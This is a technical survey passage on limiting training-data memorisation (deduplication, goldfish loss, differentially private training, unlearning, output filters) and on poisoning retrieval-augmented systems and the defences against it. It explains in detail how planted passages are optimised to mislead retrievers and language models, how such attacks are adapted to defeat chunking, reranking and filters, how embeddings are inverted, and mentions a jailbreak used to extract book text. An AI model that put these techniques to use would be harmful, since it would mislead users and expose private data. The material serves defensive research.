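One common deduplication tool takes the text starting at each position in the dataset and sorts these strings alphabetically, which puts identical passages next to each other. It then removes repeats of at least 50 tokens. Kandpal and colleagues drew a million samples from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on a web collection and the other on a deduplicated version of it. The model trained on deduplicated data emitted about a twentieth as much training text. Deduplication also tends to make training more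 efficient.

They also report that membership inference, averaged over all thresholds, was close to chance on sequences that appeared only once. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack identified 10% of these sequences, 100 times as many as guessing would.

Deduplication tools miss many near-copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted artificial 100-token sequences in training data together with altered copies, and measured how much each altered copy added to memorisation. With ten of the 100 tokens replaced, a copy added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it still added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Memorisation depended much more on overlapping tokens than on shared meaning.

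Near-copies are common even in cleaned data. In SlimPajama, a large collection already deduplicated by document, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 near-copies that differ in about 10% of their tokens. If each near-copy counts for 0.6 of an exact copy, removing all the exact repeats leaves the equivalent of 1,800 copies. This assumes that the effect adds up over thousands of copies, but the experiments used far fewer. A 50-token rule doesn't reliably catch near-copies either. In an earlier experiment in *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), four evenly spaced replacements were enough to get a 100-token sequence past such a rule.

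Models sometimes memorise text that appears only once in the training data, so removing duplicates does not fully protect passwords or medical records. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) therefore advises against training on them.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, change the training loss so that the model never learns to predict some of the tokens in a passage. For a text of L tokens, their goldfish loss is

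$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L}G_i\,\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where G_i is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens kept. The model still reads the dropped tokens as context for later ones. When it later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess usually sends it off course.

The trainer chooses the gaps with a fixed function that turns the 13 preceding tokens into a number between 0 and 1. If that number is below 1/k, the trainer drops the next token. The same passage therefore has the same gaps wherever it appears. If the gaps were random, a passage that appeared many times would have different gaps each time, and the model would eventually learn all of it.

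Hans and colleagues give an example with k = 3. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.999 to each token it has memorised and 0.95 to each token it has to guess. Its chance of reproducing 256 tokens falls from 77.4% to

$$0.999^{\,256\times 2/3}\times 0.95^{\,256/3}\approx 1.06\%$$

For 16 tokens, though, it falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%, so the method protects long passages much better than short ones. A phone number has few tokens, but its digits are harder to guess. If k = 4 and each of the ten digits is a separate token, about 6% of numbers would have no dropped digits. A typical number would have two or three, leaving an attacker 100 to 1,000 possibilities to try.

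In the harshest test, the team trained Llama-2-7B 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the same books up to 128 times. On a scale where 1 means a perfect copy, most passages scored above 0.95 with the ordinary loss and all stayed below 0.4 with the goldfish loss. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), the goldfish loss reduced exact matches to about the level of unseen text on models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Matches on the largest model rose slightly during training, probably because it had already memorised the dropped tokens during its original pretraining.

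The main drawback is that training needs more data. With k = 4, the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

The goldfish loss does not guarantee that training text can't be extracted. An attacker can try several candidates for each gap, and when k was above 3, a search that kept 30 partial texts recovered more than greedy decoding. Near-copies also weaken the method. One changed word alters the choice of gaps for the next 13 tokens, and with k = 4, a token in that stretch has only a one in 16 chance of being dropped from both copies. Membership inference still works because the model trains on most of each document. One attack, which compares the model's loss with how well a compression program shrinks the text, identified well over 60% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

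### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the whole training procedure M. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means that including the record changes the outcome less, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

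The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training averages the gradients of the B examples in a batch and moves the weights accordingly. The private version first shrinks any gradient g_i that is longer than a limit C, then adds random noise:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right)+z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

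Here η is the step size. Clipping puts a known limit on how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise is large enough to hide a movement of that size. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so the model can still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share, which is why private training needs very large batches.

If ε is 2 and a model trained without a record would output a phrase once in a million samples, a model trained with the record would output it at most e² ≈ 7.4 times in a million, plus δ. The bound holds for any prompt, even if the attacker has the weights. It applies to the average over all the models that the random training procedure might produce, so a single run could exceed it.

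The same inequality limits membership inference. If S is the set of outcomes in which the attacker decides that the record was included, then at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attacker can correctly identify the record with probability at most 0.74% plus δ. With the goldfish loss, an attack correctly identified records more than 60% of the time.

Duplicates quickly destroy the guarantee, because it covers one record at a time. If the phrase appears in k records, the general bound for removing all of them has a factor of

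$$\left(e^{\varepsilon}\right)^k=e^{k\varepsilon}$$

With ten copies, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Multiplying a probability of one in a million by this factor gives 485, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound does not limit the probability at all. Developers therefore have to remove duplicates before private training, and every near-copy that remains counts as another record.

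### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, which at its release was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (the privacy unit), each of which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

Google trained the model for 100,000 updates on 2,048 processors, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise in any one direction was about 0.61 times the largest change a single sequence could make to an update. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence took part in only about four randomly chosen updates on average, which also helps to hide its influence.

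The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. With seven copies, the bound allows a phrase's probability to rise by a factor of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million phrase certain. Google drew documents from most of its sources fewer than three times, and with two copies the factor is 55. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a patient's file that spans several sequences. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that protecting all of one user's data together would be better where the developer knows which data belongs to which user.

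Google prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from about a million passages and detected no memorisation, even when it accepted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text. This standard test misses text that repeated sampling would find, but the model's formal guarantee also covers sampling.

The table shows the loss of quality. The first three rows come from *VaultGemma*. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had the models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real article supported.

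| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Google estimates that VaultGemma is about five years behind models trained without privacy protections, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. But Ramesh and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, and it scored 50.3% on the science articles. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on these articles, even though GPT-2 could not have seen them because they were all written after 2020.

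The guarantee makes some of this loss unavoidable. The training procedure can't distinguish a fact from a secret when each appears in only one sequence, and the model may learn neither. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more candidate tokens, including false ones, so VaultGemma often writes something wrong instead of leaving the fact out.

They also fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on articles about AI systems that it had never seen. The share of supported claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without differential privacy, but was 31.6% with ε = 8, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing new about those systems. In a small experiment, GPT-2 learned none of the invented facts it was trained on at ε = 13 or below, even when each appeared 900 times during training. Those thresholds probably don't apply to a run as large as VaultGemma's, where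 huge batches dilute the noise.

VaultGemma seems to have had no larger successor. In mid-2026, Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, still described the model with 1 billion parameters. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presented a workflow for companies that want to fine-tune Gemma models privately on their own data. Private fine-tuning costs much less than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the model memorised earlier stays in the weights.

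Private training also doesn't protect what users type later. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with ε as low as 2, then correctly matched the model's internal activations to each of the 1,500 new prompts that had produced them. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that a limit on membership inference doesn't by itself stop a model from emitting a memorised string, because the string may also have come from outside the protected data.

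### Unlearning

If a person asks a company to delete their data after training, the only sure method is to train again without it. This is affordable if the system consists of many models trained on separate shards, like Ghitu and Wicker's, because the developer has to retrain only one of them. For a single large model, developers instead try unlearning, which means adjusting the finished weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the text. A simple version minimises

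$$-\mathbb{E}_{u\in\text{keep}}\big[\log p_\theta(u)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\in\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first term keeps ordinary text likely, and the second makes the unwanted text less likely. The second has the same fault as the "away" term in adversarial training, because the optimiser can keep reducing the loss by damaging the model.

Unlearning takes far less computation than retraining, but it is hard to know whether it has worked. A model that gives the text a low probability after one prompt may still give it a high probability after another. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, found short optimised prompts that made a small model produce many answers it no longer gave when prompted normally.

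Further training can also bring the text back. *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning on a small set of loosely related text can reverse unlearning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. The blog post *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data* describes a paper in which fine-tuning made leading models reproduce much more text from copyrighted books than earlier tests had obtained. An attacker who can download a model, or use a company's fine-tuning service, can try either attack.

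It may be unclear what the model should forget. Rando and colleagues point out that a language model's training data has no clear boundaries between data points, and that similar or identical content may appear in many places. For example, blogs may still quote a newspaper article that has been deleted. Hans and colleagues recommend preventing memorisation during training and using unlearning only for final corrections.

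### Blocking verbatim output

The last chance to prevent leakage is while the model is generating text. Software can store every run of, say, ten tokens from the training data and check each new token before the user sees it. If the token would complete a stored run, the software blocks it and the model has to use another. In 2022, Daphne Ippolito and others proposed storing the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but sometimes flags one that was never stored.

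With 10 bits per run, the false-alarm rate is about 0.8%, so a 1,000-token reply would have about eight harmless tokens replaced. A collection of 13 trillion tokens would need up to 16 terabytes. Doubling the memory reduces the false-alarm rate to about one token in 15,000. The filter also blocks text that people legitimately want to quote, such as a software licence.

Exact matching is easy to get around. Llama 2 70B's near-copy of *The Great Gatsby* differed from the original only in the spacing around a dash, but a filter that stored only the original text would let the altered stretch through. Blocking a token may itself lead the model to produce a near-copy. A user can also ask for the text in capital letters or with a symbol between words. Ippolito and others found that models often produce near-copies of training text, and warned in their title that preventing verbatim memorisation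 gives a false sense of privacy.

A looser matching rule catches more copies but blocks more ordinary text. A filter can also help attackers with membership inference, because if the model avoids the obvious next word, the passage is probably in the stored collection. Like other filters, it protects only a hosted model.

### Two links to classifier robustness

Privacy and robustness share some mathematics. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the inequality that defines differential privacy and replaced the two datasets with two pictures, x and x′, that differ by a small perturbation. The random procedure is now a classifier with noise added to its computation. Suppose that the noise makes the inequality hold for all perturbations up to a certain size. If the classifier's expected score for the leading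 label on the original picture is p_A, and p_B is the highest for any other label, the attack can lower the first to no less than e^{−ε}(p_A − δ) and raise the second to no more than e^ε p_B + δ. The leading label therefore stays ahead if

$$p_A>e^{2\varepsilon}p_B+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and a negligible δ, this holds for ε up to about 1.1. Cohen and colleagues later proved a larger certified radius, which is now standard for randomised smoothing.

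Neither guarantee provides the other, even though they share an inequality. Private training limits the effect of changing a training record, but the output can still change completely when the prompt changes. Smoothing limits the effect of changing the input, but a smoothed model may still have memorised its training data.

Robustness defences can also make a model leak more about its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference on image classifiers trained with six robustness defences. The attacker's advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large as for undefended classifiers. Adversarial training fits the model to a region around each training picture, which gives that picture more influence on the trained model.

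It remains unclear whether adversarial training also makes a language model's training examples easier to identify. Methods such as CAT run their inner attack on forbidden requests paired with stock refusals, so little private information would leak even if those examples became easier to identify. The conflict between robustness and privacy would matter more if, for example, a hospital used adversarial training on its own patient records.

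### Refusing a request and not knowing the text

Training against jailbreaks teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but an attacker can extract memorised text with an ordinary prefix that doesn't resemble any of them. There is therefore little reason to expect this training to make the memorised continuation less likely.

The two problems overlap when a user openly asks for the text of a book. A refusal then prevents extraction, but the text is still in the weights, so the protection lasts only until someone finds a jailbreak, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Best-of-N on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

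Protection against extraction doesn't prevent jailbreaks. Differential privacy hides what appears in a single record, but dangerous knowledge may appear in many textbooks, articles and forum posts. A privately trained model can learn this knowledge, like grammar, because it recurs across many records, and the privacy guarantee doesn't make the model refuse to share it.

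## Attacks on retrieval embeddings and defences against them

A system that looks up documents before it answers can repeat falsehoods that its language model never memorised. Anyone who can add a page to the searched collection, such as an employee who edits the company wiki, can try to make the model read a false one. The attacker does this by targeting the embeddings, which are the vectors that the search software compares.

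### How dense retrieval ranks passages

Older search software ranks documents mainly by the words they share with the query. Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead, so it can match "I can't log in" with a page called "Resetting your password". The operator cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model g turns each passage p into a vector in advance. When a query q arrives, an encoder f, often the same network, turns it into another vector. The software then scores each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

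$$s(q,p)=\frac{f(q)\cdot g(p)}{\|f(q)\|\,\|g(p)\|}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The k passages with the highest scores, usually five or ten, go into the language model's prompt along with the query.

Corpus poisoning resembles attacks on classifiers more closely than jailbreaks, prompt injection or extraction do. The attacker has a single score to raise, and it has a gradient. Evaluators need neither repeated samples nor a judge, because the embedding model normally gives a text the same vector every time and a planted passage is either among the top k or it isn't. Many embedding models are public, so the attacker can run the whole search for an effective passage locally.

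Unlike attacks on images, attacks on retrieval embeddings require a search over token swaps. They also have no original passage to stay close to, so the threat model should limit the number of planted passages instead of the size of the change.

### One passage for many questions

An attacker can't know how a user will phrase a question, so one passage has to rank highly for many phrasings. Suppose that three questions have vectors of length 1, and that each pair has a cosine of 0.6. The vector closest to all three points along their sum. The sum has length √(3 + 6 × 0.6) ≈ 2.57, and its dot product with each question is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so its cosine with each question is

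$$\frac{2.2}{2.57}\approx 0.86$$

If the best honest passage for each question has a cosine of 0.75, one planted passage at this point ranks first for all three.

For m questions with pairwise cosine c, the same calculation gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)c}{m}}$$

As the number of questions m grows, the highest cosine similarity that a single vector can have with all of them falls towards √c, where c is the cosine similarity between each pair of questions. When c is 0.6, this limit is about 0.77, so one vector can outrank legitimate passages that score 0.75 for any number of questions. When c is 0.3, the similarity falls to 0.73 with only three questions, and the attacker needs more than one passage.

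These values are upper limits, because the attacker still has to find real text whose vector lands near the chosen point. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and others found such text by repeatedly swapping tokens in a passage to raise its average similarity to a set of sample questions. They used the gradient to pick promising swaps, as GCG does. To cover a wide range of questions, they divided the samples into clusters and built one passage for each cluster. They optimised fifty passages on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. These passages misled retrieval for more than 94% of questions in collections of financial documents and forum posts that the search had never used.

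Passages built this way are mostly gibberish, so they can crowd out legitimate results but give the reader no information. GASLITE, an attack that Matan Ben-Tov and Mahmood Sharif published in 2024, keeps the text the attacker wants to spread and optimises only the extra tokens around it. They tested nine embedding models, mainly with questions about a single concept, such as a public figure. On most of the models, planted passages making up at most 0.0001% of the collection, or ten in ten million, reached the top ten for 61% to 100% of new questions about the concept. So few are enough because questions about one person have similar vectors, as in the example with a cosine of 0.6.

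### Changing the answer as well as the ranking

For an attack on a RAG system to succeed, PoisonedRAG (2024) requires that the planted passage also cause the language model to give the attacker's chosen answer. Its simplest version needs no gradients. The attacker puts the target question at the start of the passage, which brings the passage's vector close to the question's, and has a language model write the rest in support of a false answer. With five such passages per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

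A malicious passage can be retrieved without changing the model's answer. If it reaches the top five results for 90% of questions but changes the answer to only 30% of those, the attack success rate is 27%. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on three undefended language models and three sets of questions. An attack that concentrates on the retriever produced the false answer in 6% to 28% of cases, while PoisonedRAG did so in 82% to 98%.

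*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limits the attacker to a single document of at most 100 words. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer but has no access to the retriever, the language model or the other documents. Earlier attacks of this kind usually avoided mentioning the correct answer, presumably because naming it might make the model draw on what it had learned in training. DenialRAG names the correct answer and gives a made-up reason for rejecting it.

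The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions when an attacker plants one document in the real collection. In the other attacks, the planted document states the false answer, describes the correct one as out of date, or gives the model an instruction, as in prompt injection.

| Model | Assertion | Claimed update | Instruction | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 77% | 50% | 89% |
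| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 54% | 44% |

No attack is the strongest on every model, so testing with only one can make a system look much safer than it is. Newer models aren't consistently harder to mislead. The claimed-update attack worked far better on GPT-5.5 than on the older GPT-4o, perhaps because the newer model is more likely to accept that its knowledge is out of date.

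The denial accounts for much of DenialRAG's effectiveness. Averaged over four models, removing it cut the success rate on Natural Questions from 79.0% to 58.5%, and moving it to the end of the passage cut the rate to 65.0%. But these figures count any reply that contains the false answer, even if the reply rejects it. A model given a passage about two competing answers may well mention both, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

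An attacker can also spread a false claim across several documents. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) plant five short articles per question. Each is mostly harmless but supports the same false claim in a different way. One might blur the difference between two answers, and another might present the false answer as background knowledge. The researchers tested 108 combinations of retriever, model and database and used regression to separate the effects. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points, because more of the planted articles reached the model together. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the rate by 8.4 points, and poisoning that copy too raised it by 11.0 points.

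Such an attack is hard to catch by checking documents one at a time. Pereira and colleagues scored the planted text for signs of poisoning, and most of it passed as normal. But they devised the scoring rule themselves, and it gives the most points for stating the false claim outright, which the attack mostly avoids.

### Chunking and reranking

Besides comparing vectors, many real search systems cut each uploaded document into chunks, and the attacker doesn't control where the cuts fall. They also use a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each promising chunk and reorders the chunks. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that these two steps defeat most attacks optimised on whole documents. Three earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, succeeded in 84% to 96% of cases against a system with only a retriever, but in 12% to 37% when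 chunking and reranking were added.

Chunking breaks up the optimised text. To measure the damage, Nie and colleagues divided the best chunk's similarity to the query by that of the whole document:

$$\frac{\max_{c}\, s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

Here D is the planted document and c runs over its chunks. With chunks of 128 characters, the three attacks had median ratios between 0.30 and 0.34. A reranker also tends to rank a passage higher if it answers the question clearly, whatever its vector.

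An attacker who knows that the system uses chunking and reranking can optimise the attack against both. The team's own attack, CRCP, optimises the document over several chunk sizes and randomly shifts the cuts, so that the attack doesn't depend on where they fall. It also adds the reranker's score to the objective and makes each part of the document readable by itself. CRCP succeeded in 89% to 96% of cases against the full system, so chunking and reranking had stopped the earlier attacks only because those attacks weren't optimised against them.

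The reranker's score contributed much of CRCP's improvement. Without it, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 92.2% to 55.8%, and an attack that optimised only the similarity score reached 14.2%. The attacker needs a reranker of the same general kind as the victim's, but not the same one. Four published defences let through between 65% and 86% of CRCP attacks.

The success rates again include some replies that also gave the correct answer. When PoisonedRAG attacked GPT-4o without chunking, 88.2% of replies counted as successful attacks and 32.6% contained the correct answer, so at least a fifth did both. For CRCP against the full system, at least 6% did both.

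### Recovering text from vectors

In embedding inversion, an attacker who has obtained stored vectors, for example from a badly secured database, tries to reconstruct the text they came from. The attacker doesn't add anything to the collection. In 2023, John Morris and others trained a model to guess the text, embed its guess, compare the result with the stolen vector and correct the guess, over several rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as full names from clinical notes.

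A hospital should therefore protect the vectors of its records as carefully as the records themselves. Defences against planted passages would not help here, because the attacker only reads the vectors and doesn't need to influence a ranking.

### Defences in the retriever

If a poisoned passage ranks highly because of a few tokens, the retriever may be able to reduce their influence. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two ways to do this. One of them, RAGPart, cuts each document into N fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the vectors of every combination of k fragments. It searches once for each combination and returns the documents that appear most often across the searches.

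With N = 5 and k = 3, there are ten groups. Suppose that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment, so a group goes wrong only if it includes at least two. If two fragments are poisoned, three of the ten groups go wrong, and the benign documents still win the vote. If three are poisoned, seven groups go wrong, and the argument no longer works. This is not a certificate, because the assumption that one poisoned fragment does no harm is plausible but unproven.

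RAGMask checks the documents that rank highest for a query. In each document, it hides one short stretch of tokens at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by at least a threshold δ, RAGMask deletes that stretch. After checking all the documents, it ranks them again.

RAGPart and RAGMask were tested against four attacks on four retrievers. An attack succeeded if it got any malicious document into the results. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded for 10% to 95% of queries. RAGPart (with N = 5 and k = 3) reduced this to at most 14%, and RAGMask to at most 9%. But RAGPart made ordinary search much worse. With the Contriever retriever on Natural Questions, the share of queries that returned at least one relevant document fell from 78% to 54%, and with another retriever it fell from 55% to 18%.

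RAGMask's threshold controls a similar trade-off. Without the defence, search on a set of financial questions found a relevant document for 74% of queries, and the strongest attack succeeded for 95%. The table shows the results for stretches of ten tokens.

| Threshold δ | Queries with a relevant document | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |

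A low threshold also hurts honest documents, since a page about passwords owes much of its similarity to the word "password".

When Pathmanathan and colleagues ran one token-swap attack for longer, its success rate against an undefended retriever rose from 16% to 90%. It still succeeded at most 2% of the time against RAGPart and 6% against RAGMask, but the search targeted the undefended retriever, so the attack was not adapted to either defence. The researchers argue that an attacker could beat RAGPart's averaging only with fragments whose vectors are unusually long, and that these would be easy to spot.

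That is true if the attacker poisons only one fragment, but an attacker who writes the whole document can poison all of them. Suppose every fragment has a vector u_i of length 1 and a cosine of at least s with the query vector q, which also has length 1. The average ū of any group then satisfies

$$\bar u\cdot q\ge s,\qquad \|\bar u\|\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\bar u\cdot q}{\|\bar u\|}\ge s$$

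Averaging does not lower such a document's score, and no vector is unusually long. CRCP builds roughly this kind of document to survive chunking, so it would be a natural adaptive test of RAGPart.

ProGRank looks for unstable passages without deleting any text. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, start from the idea that a similarity score which depends on a few optimised tokens will react erratically when some of them go missing. The software makes 20 randomly disturbed runs for each passage, dropping some of its tokens and some of the network's internal signals. In each run it computes the gradient g_r of the score with respect to a small part of the retriever's weights. It then measures how well the R gradients agree:

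$$\frac{\left\|\frac1R\sum_r g_r\right\|}{\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_r\|g_r\|^2}}$$

If every run gives the same gradient, the value is 1. If half the runs give some gradient a and the other half give zero, it is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71. ProGRank lowers the score of passages whose gradients agree poorly across runs, adds a second penalty for runs far from the average, and applies both mainly to passages near the top of the ranking.

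ProGRank reduced the average success rate of PoisonedRAG and two gradient-based attacks from 68–88%, depending on the question set, to at most 3.3%. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded only 1.6% to 4.9% of the time, but the paper gives too little detail to judge how strong they were. On multi-step questions without an attack, the answer quality score fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Each query took about 4.7 seconds, although ProGRank ranked only 50 clean passages plus the planted ones. A real system would first have to narrow millions of passages to a short list.

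Yin and colleagues don't claim that every poisoned passage is unstable. A fluent false article contains no optimised tokens, so its similarity to the question may be as stable as an accurate article's.

Developers could also train the retriever itself on adversarial passages. Retrievers normally learn to score a relevant passage p⁺ above irrelevant ones. The adversarial version searches during training for a planted passage p̃ that the current retriever ranks too highly, and minimises

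$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,p^+)}\left[\max_{\tilde p}\,-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}+e^{s(q,\tilde p)/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. This is the min-max problem from image classifiers, with a ranking in place of a label. It should work best against gibberish, because no user is looking for that, although an attacker can run a new search against the trained retriever. The training also changes the vectors, so the operator has to embed the whole collection again.

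Neither this training nor the other retriever defences can do much about a well-written false statement. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. A retriever that ranks by subject is working correctly when it returns this document, because the subject matches the question. Training on such examples might teach the retriever some facts, but the documents themselves may be the only source for a fact such as a company's new support number.

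### Limiting the influence of retrieved passages

A second group of defences changes how the language model handles a poisoned passage once the retriever has returned it. Usually, all the retrieved passages go into one prompt, where each token can attend to every earlier token, including those in other passages. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, present SDAG, a method that blocks attention between passages. A token in a passage can attend only to the instructions and to earlier tokens of the same passage, while the question and the reply can still attend to everything.

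The change needs no training, only control of the attention mask, which sets which tokens can attend to which. With one planted passage among five, the change cut the attack success rate for Llama-8B on Natural Questions from 41% to 17% and raised accuracy from 33% to 37%. With two planted passages, the success rate fell only from 52% to 39%. The reply still draws on both passages, so their agreement can affect it even though neither passage influenced the other.

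The proposed explanation is that planted passages distort how the model represents the genuine ones. This can't be the full explanation, because in the main test the planted passage came last, and earlier passages never attend to later ones. The planted passage may instead have been less convincing when it could no longer attend to the genuine text.

Dekel and colleagues also let the attacker read the legitimate passages, or revise the planted passage after seeing the model's reply. SDAG remained more robust than ordinary attention in both tests. Without an attack, SDAG made answers less accurate until the team briefly fine-tuned the model to work with the blocked attention. The operator of a system built on a commercial model usually can't change the attention mask.

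ShieldRAG searches in two rounds. After the first, it discards passages that share suspiciously few or many words with the question, and the model answers from each remaining passage separately. ShieldRAG then runs a new search for each candidate answer, excluding the passages already used. Finally, the model removes unsupported claims from the new evidence, writes down information relevant to the question from its own training, and combines the two.

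The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions, where each planted document came from one of three attacks chosen at random. TrustRAG is an older defence that removes groups of very similar passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. RobustRAG takes a vote over separate answers.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 1 planted document | 3 planted | 5 planted |
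|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 22% | 41% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 15% | 40% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

With retrieval switched off, the model answered 81% of these questions correctly, slightly more than with ordinary retrieval. A defence that draws on what the model learned in training therefore has an advantage here that it wouldn't have on a company wiki, where the model can't recall the correct support number. When Wei and colleagues removed the step in which the model writes down what it recalls, the attack's success rate with five planted documents rose from 5% to 14%.

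The adaptive test used multi-step questions. An attacker who knew the word-overlap thresholds had GPT-4o rewrite the planted documents until they passed the first filter, with up to ten rewrites per question. The average number of planted documents that survived the filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27, and the attack success rate rose from 20% to 27%. This attack is fairly weak by the standards of Nasr and colleagues. It also did not target the second search or the final answer, which Wei and colleagues leave for later work. ShieldRAG calls the language model about nine times per question and takes nearly five times as long as ordinary retrieval.

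### A certificate from separate answers

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and others published in 2024, is the only defence here with a proof of robustness. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and the software combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore change only one of these answers, even if it contains an instruction that the model obeys.

Suppose that the software retrieves ten passages. Without an attack, seven of the separate answers are A, two are B, and one says that the passage doesn't help. An attacker who replaces k passages can at worst turn k votes for A into votes for B, so A still wins if

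$$7-k>2+k$$

The majority answer stays the same when one or two passages are replaced. With two replaced, the vote is 5 to 4, and with three it is 4 to 5, so the answer changes. The same rule applies to voting over shards of training data.

An attacker who can only add passages does less damage, because each new passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. Suppose the ninth passage gave B and the tenth gave no answer. Three planted passages would push out those two and at most one that gave A, so A would still win by at least 6 votes to 4. A fourth planted passage could produce a tie.

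For questions with free-text answers, two correct replies may use different words, so counting identical replies doesn't work. One version of RobustRAG has the model reply from each passage separately, collects keywords that appear in enough of the replies, and has the model write a final answer from them. Another version combines the next-token probabilities computed from each passage separately at each step of generation.

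The proof holds for any wording of the planted passages, but only for a limited number of them, and the vote does not limit how many are retrieved. When Wei and colleagues tested RobustRAG with five retrieved passages, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 71% to 95% of cases, since planted passages could make up most or all of the five. An operator could limit planted passages by retrieving at most one passage per author, although an attacker with several accounts would get around that.

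RobustRAG also assumes that single passages can answer the question. Suppose a user asks in which country a film's director was born. Of the ten retrieved passages, one names the director, another gives that person's birthplace, and eight are irrelevant. The model can't answer from any one passage alone, so the correct country gets no votes. A planted passage that states a false country then wins by one vote to none. The operator can require at least three matching answers, which stops the attack but still leaves the question unanswered.

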